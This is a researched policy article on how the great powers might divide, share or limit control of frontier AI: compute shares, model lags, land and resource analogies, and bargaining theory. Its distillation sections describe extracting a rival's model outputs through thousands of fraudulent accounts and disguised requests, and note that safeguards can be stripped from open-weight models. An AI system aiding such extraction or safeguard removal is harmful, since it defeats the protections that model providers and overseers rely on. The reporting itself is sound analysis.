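# Proposals to divide or share influence over frontier AI among the great powers

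## What could be divided, and who holds it now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Under proposals to divide or share influence over it, the United States, China and other major states would agree on who may build, own or use these systems instead of racing for sole control of them. Many of the proposals look ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. Most come from scholars and research institutes, not governments. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but that agreement was not an offer to divide influence over it.

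These proposals mostly respond to the same few fears, one of which is a rival's monopoly. In the American debate, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful technology in history. States other than the two leaders have their own version of this fear. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes their choice as one between dependency and weakness. They can buy American or Chinese systems and accept that the seller's side can copy data, cut the service or keep the best models back, or they can go without and fall behind.

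Another fear is that a race would lead developers to cut corners on safety. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues raised this concern in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting. They also saw signs of a military arms race in AI, which leads to the last fear, war over the outcome. A state that expects its rival to win for good may sabotage or attack it while it still can.

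### From the chip factory to the customer

An agreement has to specify what it covers, and "AI" is too vague. An AI system passes through several stages before it reaches a user, and a state can do different things at each one.

One thing that could be divided is compute, the computing power used to build and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of this computing power worldwide, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The chips also need fast memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, and a packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. So neither the United States nor China has the whole supply chain within its borders.

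At this stage, a state can mostly just withhold chips and the equipment used to make them. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, dates American controls on chipmaking equipment for China to 2019 and controls on AI chips to 2022, with further tightening in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped chip exports to most countries, but Washington has since rescinded the caps.

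A state can also allocate compute, and the United States does so by deciding how many AI chips its main rival, China, may buy. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) summarises licence records that a congressional committee chair published in 2026. They cover requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, of which the export bureau approved 879,868, about a quarter. However, the records mark several of the largest orders as not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the chips in question. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) adds that chip production now limits the whole AI build-out, which gives Washington more leverage over who gets chips.

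China's alternative is to make its own AI chips, and Huawei is its leading supplier. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could be around 1% by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory that year, it would reach only about 11%.

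Data centres, where the chips are installed, are the part of the chain most like land, because each one stands in a single country, draws on its power grid and is subject to its courts. The host state can therefore tax them, inspect them or turn off the electricity. They also vary widely in size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that cost $6.4 billion, and its estimated capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the host, the owner of the chips and the user can belong to different countries. Egan describes a May 2025 deal under which the United Arab Emirates would build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and the United States would let it import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with American companies helping to operate the site. A treaty would have to specify whose compute that is.

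A developer creates a model through a training run, a long computation in a data centre. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to over $20 billion. A state could own the laboratory, hand out time on a national computer, or forbid runs above a set size. However, a fixed size limit would restrict capability less over time. Egan reports that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months, so after two years the same result takes roughly an eighth of the FLOP.

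Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A state can guard that file or order a company to guard it, but it cannot recall copies that get out. Because weights are so easy to copy, dividing them is very different from dividing chips. Most of China's leading developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

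The last part of the chain is inference, which means running the finished model for users. Training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of inference grows with every user. A company that keeps its weights private can sell only the model's answers and can cut off a customer or a country at once, so access is the easiest part of the chain to grant and to take away. Access can also leak a model's capabilities through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. Egan reports a widespread belief that R1 drew on OpenAI's know-how, whether through distillation or through talk at Silicon Valley parties.

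Every stage of the chain also involves know-how of this kind, which people carry in their heads. No government holds it the way it holds a building, and the two leading countries have less of a claim on it than on the chips. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, Abecassis and colleagues count 87 who come from or work in a country other than those two.

### Three counts of the world's compute

Compute is the easiest part of the chain to count, and national shares of it appear in nearly every proposal. Almost all of those shares come from Epoch AI, which has counted compute in three ways and got a different result each time.

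Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit is a chip's peak speed at low-precision arithmetic divided by that of one Nvidia H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half. The unit is convenient but a bit crude, because peak speed leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one year the world's raw compute grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold.

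In the best-known split, published by Abecassis and colleagues in 2025, the United States has about 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%. These figures come from Epoch AI's count of known GPU clusters, large groups of chips wired to work together, by the country where they stood in May 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. A chart in the *Blueprint* gives 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States in October 2025, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7. That comes to about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. The dates may be some months apart, but not by enough to explain the gap. The 75% appears to be a share of the clusters that researchers could see, which were a small part of what existed.

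The newest count, from October 2026, instead uses customs records and domestic production data to sort all AI chips supplied since 2022 by the country where they ended up. A third, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), sorts chips by buyer, regardless of location, using company accounts and analysts' estimates.

| What Epoch AI counted | As of | United States | China | Everyone else |
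|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Chips supplied since 2022, by destination | June 2026 | 72% | about 10%, including Chinese-made chips | about 18% |
| Chips, by owner | end of 2025 | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% | under 25%, including other American firms |

The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's customs figures, puts it at 60% to 63% of each year's new computing power from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share of the chips by number at 18%, nearly double its share by computing power. Anyone drafting a quota would have to choose between counting chips and counting computing power, and the choice would matter a lot to Beijing.

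China's low share by owner leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into the country. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Adding that many would lift China's share by owner only from about 5% to about 8%. 80,000 Hours puts American compute at roughly 16 times China's, which is close to the ratio implied by the count by owner, while the customs count implies a ratio of about seven.

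The customs figures are the best available measure of how much compute is on each country's territory, because they are the newest and do not depend on spotting individual sites. None of the three counts measures who is ahead. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours, on a small fraction of the compute. The totals will also change quickly. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so within about a year of signing a treaty, most of the world's compute would consist of chips made after the parties signed.

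Other countries are far behind the United States and China, and further behind in training than in chips. Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train them. Europe plans to have five "gigafactories" of more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, according to Abecassis and colleagues. But their memo argues for a joint project among middle-sized states, so they have good reason to make the gap look closable.

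### The owners are mostly companies

The American government owns very little of the 72% attributed to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the total, roughly five times what all Chinese companies combined are known to own.

The owners of AI compute are not always its users. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all their compute. Under the plan for one cluster in Abilene, Texas, the builder would lease it to Oracle, Oracle would provide it to Microsoft, and Microsoft would provide it to OpenAI. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that cloud customers can be anywhere, so a machine's location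 does not determine who uses it.

Private firms own much of America's AI hardware, so a president could not simply sign it away in a bargain with another government. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. He also describes the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk while using its model in military operations. Washington can license, forbid and buy, but to divide or share the assets themselves it would have to pass laws that bind their owners. Private firms own much of the hardware in China too, but Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party controls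 them. If he is right, Beijing could probably carry out a promise about compute with less trouble at home. It is less clear whether outsiders could verify that it had, because they can see little of its data centres now.

### Dividing, sharing and limiting

Writers on the subject often confuse dividing, sharing and limiting, which are three different things a deal might do. Suppose two states have a hundred data centres between them. They could divide them by taking fifty each to run as they please, share them by putting all hundred under a joint board in which both have a say, or limit them by agreeing to build no more, whoever owns the existing ones. Dividing requires each side only to keep to its own part, while sharing requires rivals to work together every day, and limiting requires each to believe that the other is keeping to the limit.

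Real proposals mix these. A treaty that fixes each state's portion of the world's chips divides them, and if it also caps the total it limits them. Six mechanisms cover most of what writers have put forward:

- Under spheres of influence, each leading power supplies and leads its own group of states and stays out of the other's, with the American-led Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as possible beginnings.
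- Fixed shares of computing power would give each state a set portion of the world's AI chips, or a set ratio to its rivals.
- International zones would place research or data centres on ground that no single power controls.
- In a jointly owned project, several states pool money, chips and staff and hold the resulting models in common.
- National ownership under joint control leaves each state its own systems but gives the others a veto over certain steps, such as a very large training run.
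- Access in return for restraint offers states that give up building frontier AI a guaranteed use of it and a part of the profits.

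## How chips, models and know-how differ from land

States have divided territory for centuries, and most of the mechanisms proposed for AI carry over methods that governments first used on land or natural resources. Those methods depended on what land is like. Six of its properties matter here:

- Land is rival, meaning that one party's use takes away from another's. Two armies cannot both hold the same valley.
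- It is excludable, because the holder can keep others out.
- It is fixed in place, so it stays on the side of the line where the negotiators put it.
- It is visible, and a rival can check from outside who holds it.
- It is durable. A province is still worth having twenty years after the treaty.
- It is measurable, so both sides can agree on how much each of them has.

AI depends on several layers, from the machines that make chips to the people who design models, and none of them is like land in every respect. The entries below are rough judgements.

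| Layer | Rival | Excludable | Fixed in place | Visible | Durable | Measurable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines and chip factories | yes | yes | nearly | yes | for decades | yes |
| Chips | yes | mostly | no | poorly | for a few years | yes, in several ways |
| Data centres and power | yes | yes | yes | mostly | the building, not its contents | yes, in megawatts |
| Algorithms | no | only while secret | no | no | until a better one arrives | roughly |
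| Model weights | no | until someone copies or publishes them | no | no | for months at the frontier | only by tests that disagree |
| Inference services | partly | yes, but answers leak | no | to the seller | while the seller continues | yes, by usage |
| Researchers | their time, not their knowledge | partly | no | mostly | yes, if they keep up | poorly |

### Machines, chips and buildings

Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, resemble land about as closely as anything in AI does. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines used to make the most advanced chips. Each is about the size of a bus, costs well over $100 million and depends on ASML's engineers to keep it running, so a government can withhold both the machine and its maintenance. Chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide.

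The chip supply chain is hard to divide because it depends on so few companies. Two states can split a hundred factories more easily than they can split one supplier. The equipment maker ASML is Dutch and the chipmaker TSMC is Taiwanese, so Washington and Beijing would be bargaining over assets that neither of them owns.

Chips are rival too, because a chip running one user's job is unavailable to everyone else. But they are valuable and easy to carry, and once a data centre has installed them, customers in other countries can use them over the internet. Any deal that assigns chips to countries therefore has to address smuggling and remote rental.

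A large data centre is much easier to find. It can draw as much electricity as a city, and its power lines and cooling equipment show up in satellite images. Inspectors could measure its power supply without learning anything about the models inside, which makes the megawatt a convenient unit for an agreement. But the same megawatts support more computation each time the operator replaces the chips with more efficient ones.

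### Why a share of the chips loses value

A chip usually still works after several years, but it loses value, partly because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. By Nvidia's specifications, the B200 chip does a bit more than twice as many operations per second as the H100, which came out about two years earlier, and draws about 1,000 watts instead of 700. A site with a fixed power supply therefore gets roughly 60% more computation by switching to B200s, so operators who are short of power have a reason to retire chips that still work. The large American cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years.

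The bigger loss is in a state's share of the world total. The world's raw compute grew 2.6-fold in one year, and its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold (see the first section). A state that began that year with 10% of each and bought nothing would have ended it with just under 4% of the compute and just over 2% of the agent capacity. Whoever controls the supply of new chips can therefore undo a division without touching anything the other side holds. An agreement to share compute would have to guarantee deliveries every year, whereas a state can hand over territory once.

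Better methods of designing and training models let the same chips do more. The usual estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which is wide enough to undermine a treaty that limits chips. After two years, a fixed set of chips would do the work of about three times as many if the true figure is 14 months, and about 28 times as many if it is five.

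Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, or a halving every six months. That guess falls inside the interval, but neither estimate covers the models of 2026.

Some states may also benefit more than the average, and others less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known improvements from small models and could account for only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had found. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help most at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, better algorithms help a state with a lot of compute more than a state with little, and a small share of compute is even less useful than its size suggests.

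A frozen stock of chips can therefore do more every year and still fall further behind. Negotiators worried about what a given amount of compute can do would have to keep lowering their limits, while those worried about the balance between the parties would have to keep giving the weaker side more compute.

### Ideas, files, services and people

An algorithm is an idea, so two states can use it at the same time without getting in each other's way. Only secrecy keeps a rival from using it, and secrecy is hard to maintain because AI researchers publish papers, release code and change jobs. If a rival starts using the same method, it is hard to tell whether its researchers stole it, read about it or discovered it themselves.

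Researchers are a mixed case because each can work full-time at only one laboratory, but what they know can end up in several. Governments can refuse visas, restrict travel and prosecute theft. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, a case mentioned in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Proving that someone took a file is much easier than policing what an employee remembers after moving to a new job.

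Model weights differ most clearly from land. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that a model is computer code, which its holder can copy endlessly at no cost. If the United States gave China its best model, it would still have that model, whereas a state that cedes a province loses it. The leader in a race for weights could in principle end the race at any moment by handing over a copy.

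Goldstein and Salib see two obstacles to this. First, outsiders can't see a model's weights, so a state could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. Second, models need chips to run. A country with one ten-thousandth of its rival's inference compute could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model. The two powers would therefore have to bargain over chips even if they shared every model, and Goldstein and Salib want them to split inference compute roughly equally.

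An inference service runs a copyable model file on scarce chips. It is partly rival, because a provider has limited capacity. It is also excludable, as in June 2026, when foreign users temporarily lost access to some American models. But customers keep the answers they have already bought.

### How long a lead in models lasts

Open-weight models offer the best evidence of how quickly capability spreads, because anyone in any country can download them. If they trail the best private models by a few months, a state shut out of those private models has to wait about that long for a comparable one.

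Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the world's best model by an average of four months. It used an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. It then averaged the gaps. The test favors open models because an open model counted as level if it beat the leader in at least 5% of the statistical resamplings of the results. When Epoch AI instead required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

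Open models trailed by an average of 8 points on the index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An earlier analysis by the same group found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the index shows no sign that open models are about to catch up.

Four months probably understates the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that the leading private laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also cautions that people who run private tests often use outside hosting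 companies to keep their questions secret, and that these companies may run the models badly.

US government testers have found somewhat longer lags. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on an April 2026 test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it, in December 2025.

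Governments are especially interested in the lag in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months in July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best private models released four months earlier.

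AISI also placed the models in simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this second result less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A stalled attack also does not show whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

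The gap seems to have stopped narrowing, according to the newest figures. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills and matched the private frontier of six to seven months earlier. AISI had warned that no one could predict from its July result whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two American models made in April.

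How far behind a model is also depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, "vaulted into the top tier of global AI" in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and beat the leading American models at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena. But when the British and American institutes tested it on 41 real flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it averaged 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. A treaty that promised two states "equally capable" models would have to specify which of these tests counts.

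For general ability, the lag is between four and eight months. That is too short to build a lasting order on, just as a territorial settlement that expired after eight months would be worthless. But it could be long enough for a state to patch software before attackers get the same tools, or to carry out a military operation.

### What distillation can carry across a border

Chinese laboratories may reach the same results independently, so a short lag does not prove that anything leaked. American officials mostly blame distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and describes the method well.

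In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The Chinese team keeps the solution to a hard problem after the American company has paid for the computation that solved it. Distillation therefore weakens controls on chips as well as on models, though it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

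Private companies have reported much larger efforts. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which may help explain why providers have trouble telling such traffic from ordinary heavy use. Just Security traces the suspicion to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface.

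In September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, went further in an advisory quoted by CyberScoop, describing distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The advisory lists which model each of six Chinese companies targeted and how they disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

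China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless the next day. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also complain that the advisory contained no evidence. Outsiders cannot settle that point, because the best evidence would be in the American companies' account records.

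Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the narrowing gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, but two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Neither account is disinterested, because the official is defending a policy and the developers' reputation is at stake.

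The Kimi K3 results offer a partial test. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why the model is good at general tasks and weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who copied Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. The results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less work into hacking. The timing is also a problem, because Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 less than seven weeks later, in mid-July. That might be enough time for a final stage of training, but hardly for training the whole model.

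If the suggestion is right, distillation can transfer only what the seller lets customers see. Axios reported in April that Kratsios expects detection to improve and doubts that companies relying on distillation can keep their gains. A laboratory that learns only from a leader's answers would also stay behind the leader, a risk the Shanghai researchers raised in their paper.

### Can hardware be split when models cannot?

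A commentary that Caixin Global summarised in September 2026 claims that hardware can split between an American and a Chinese camp but models cannot. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border. People all over the world already run Chinese open-weight models, however, and no one can recall them. A ban would require governments to police every developer, and distillation leaves almost no trace. The commentary expects two separate chip industries to form while software still passes between the camps in both directions, so the division would be expensive without making either side more secure.

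There is good evidence that chips are easier to hold back than capability. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, finds that Chinese chips still fall short of Nvidia's while Chinese models are closing in on American ones. Still, the hardware split is not clean. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the export controls, and the commentary itself warns that China may learn to make advanced lithography machines, which would remove the main means of withholding chips.

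The second half is too strong, because it holds only once a developer has published a model's weights. AISI explains that the developer can then no longer monitor users, cut them off or withdraw the model, and that users can strip out its safeguards. But developers can choose not to publish. Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. The restriction seems to have been brief, since Epoch AI was ranking the model as open-weight by mid-October. But if Beijing ordered its laboratories to stop publishing, the rest of the world would lose its easiest route to near-frontier models, and the lag of four to eight months would probably grow.

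Distillation is also easier to detect than the commentary suggests. It may be nearly impossible to detect in a finished model, but the seller can look for it in its own logs, which is where Anthropic says it found the 24,000 accounts. A company that served only vetted customers, or kept its best model for its own use, would give a rival much less to copy, but it would also earn less and have less influence abroad. States can therefore keep models divided as long as they accept the loss of income and influence that comes with secrecy, but only until the other side develops comparable models on its own.

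Comparing AI with land also makes past divisions look simpler than they were. Rivers and oilfields cross borders, so governments have had to find other ways to divide them. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India the use of three rivers and Pakistan the use of three others, even though most of the six flow from one country into the other. The treaty survived several wars before India suspended it in 2025.

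In 1922, the American states along the Colorado River divided its water into fixed amounts based on unusually wet years, and they have argued over the shortfall ever since. A compute quota based on one year's chips and algorithms would also stop matching actual conditions, and much sooner.

Oil and gas are more like models than land is, because a well on one side of a border can drain oil or gas from under the other side. Shortly before invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq accused it of taking oil from their shared Rumaila field. Britain and Norway handled this problem better at the Frigg gas field in the North Sea. In 1976 they agreed to treat the field as a single unit with one operator, and to give about 61% of the gas to Norway and 39% to Britain.

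The agreement between Britain and Norway to share the Frigg gas field worked because engineers from both countries could estimate how much gas there was and measure what came out. There is no comparable way yet to measure model capability. On the other hand, copying a model leaves the original intact, whereas gas that Norway sold was no longer available to Britain. The leading country would still lose its advantage by sharing a model, and whether it will give that up depends on what it fears the other side would do with an equal model.

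## When rivals can agree on a division and keep to it

States worried about what a rival would do with its share long before AI, and political scientists have a standard model of when that worry rules out a deal. Fearon (1995) built it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to explain why states go to war even though war harms both sides and both would do better to agree in advance on whatever the war would have decided.

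### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a good worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, but the war also leaves A worse off by a and B worse off by b, in the same units as the good. A can therefore expect p − a from a war and prefers any larger share. B can expect 1 − p − b. If A's share is x, B gets 1 − x, which it prefers to war if x is below p + b. So both states prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

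For example, say A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the losses from fighting would equal 10% of the good's value for A and 15% for B. A then expects 50% of the value from a war and B expects 25%, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 50% and 75% of the good. The width of this range equals the combined losses, a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

When one side is stronger, the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war shifts in its favor but doesn't disappear. If A had an 80% chance of winning and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting, A would accept no less than 70% and would reject an equal split. Goldstein and Salib's proposal that the United States and China split inference compute roughly equally has this problem if Washington believes it would probably win a race.

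The same arithmetic applies to an AI race if "winning" means being first to build a decisive system and the losses include the risk of an accident that harms everyone. The more seriously leaders take that risk, the wider the range of deals they will accept.

### Why states miss deals that both would prefer

Fearon gives three reasons why even rational leaders might fail to reach a settlement: they hide information from each other, the good they are disputing cannot be divided, or they cannot rely on each other's promises.

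To show how hidden information can prevent a settlement, he imagines two players dividing $100. Either can instead force a fight for all of it, which costs each of them $20. At even odds a fight is worth $30 to each, so they can settle anywhere from $31 to $69. But if each is privately sure of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. They can't reliably share what they know, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and proving it may mean losing the advantage. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of beating Russia at about even if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. If Japan had explained its war plan, the Russians might have changed their minds, but the plan would have been less likely to work.

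A government with a much better AI model in reserve would be in Japan's position. It could prove its lead by demonstrating, say, a new way to break into computer networks, but the rival would then patch its own networks against it.

Some goods also look impossible to split, such as a throne or being first to a decisive AI system. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this is not a separate cause of war. Suppose A would win an indivisible good with probability 0.6 and war would destroy a fifth of its value. War is then worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both should prefer the lottery. But whoever loses the draw can refuse to accept it and fight. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties to a contract dispute the cost of a trial only if the ruling binds them.

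Indivisibility is therefore a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. If Powell is right, even a winner-takes-all race leaves room for a bargain. The winner could, for instance, owe the loser part of the proceeds, though the main difficulty would be making the winner pay.

Powell also thinks that scholars have relied too heavily on hidden information to explain war. By 1939 Britain had grown more certain of what Hitler wanted, and had learned that it would rather fight than satisfy him. For the same reason, inspections of AI projects could ease tensions if they showed that a rival was a year behind, but could give the inspecting government a reason to attack if they showed that the rival was about to take a permanent lead.

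### A promise that the stronger side will not keep

Commitment is hardest when the balance of power is shifting. A two-period version of Fearon's model of preventive war illustrates this. Two rivals, A and B, divide a good worth 1 in each period. A's chance of winning a war is p1 now and p2 later, and the winner of a war now gets the good in both periods. A makes the offers, and war reduces B's payoff by b whether it happens now or later.

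It is easiest to start with the second period. B would then get 1 − p2 − b by fighting, so A offers just that much and B accepts. In the first period A can offer B at most the whole good, which is worth 1. The most B can get by keeping the peace is therefore 1 + (1 − p2 − b), or 2 − p2 − b. If B fights at once, it gets 2(1 − p1) − b, or 2 − 2p1 − b. The cost b cancels, and B prefers to fight at once whenever p2 is more than twice p1. (This assumes that p2 + b is no more than 1, because A cannot take more than the whole good.)

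With b at 0.1, one case on each side of the line looks like this:

| A's chance of winning | B's payoff from fighting now | The most B can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | B fights |
| 0.3, then 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | a deal is possible |

If A's chance will rise only to 0.5, A can keep the peace by taking just under 10% of the good at first and 60% later.

Even when A's chance of winning a war will rise to 0.8 in the second period, there is a deal that both sides would prefer to war. If war costs each side 0.1, fighting now would give A an expected 0.5 and B 1.3. A promise to leave B 70% of the good in both periods would give A 0.6 and B 1.4, so each would be better off by 0.1. But in the second period A could take 90% instead of 30%, and B would have no better choice than to accept. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the promise, even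 though neither side has hidden anything and neither wants a war.

The factor of two comes from having only two periods. In Powell's version the periods go on forever and war destroys a fraction d of the good. If both states are patient, the declining one attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the good, the threshold is 25 percentage points, so a jump from 0.3 to 0.8 still leads to war and a jump from 0.3 to 0.5 still doesn't. Powell's general condition for war is that the shift within a single period exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting, so states can avoid war during a large shift if it comes slowly enough.

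Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not necessarily an attack. German leaders before 1914 saw Russia's military power growing and expected it to push harder in the Balkans, at the expense of their Austrian ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was stronger it would have had strong reason to push anyway. Similarly, Beijing could fear an American lead in AI because it expected worse terms on trade or Taiwan, even if it did not expect an attack.

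The promise that fails can also be domestic. Powell describes a ruling faction that expects victory abroad to keep it in office. Its opponents would gain from peace and could in principle share those gains with the faction, but they can't credibly promise to do so once they are in power. A division of AI that was good for a country could fail because its leaders would lose by it.

In theory, the rising state can avoid a war and gain by limiting its own growth. If A in the example held its later chance of winning to 0.6, B would no longer gain by attacking, and A would end up with 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it expects from a war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one power gained territory, the others expected it to let them gain some too. A leader in AI could hand over chips or a copy of its best model, or give up a training run, but its rival must be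 able to check that the leader has limited itself.

### When the good itself creates power

So far A's strength has grown for reasons outside the bargain, but often the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength. A state that cedes a province, for example, loses the taxes and soldiers it supplies, and so bargains from a weaker position later. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that this mostly doesn't lead to war.

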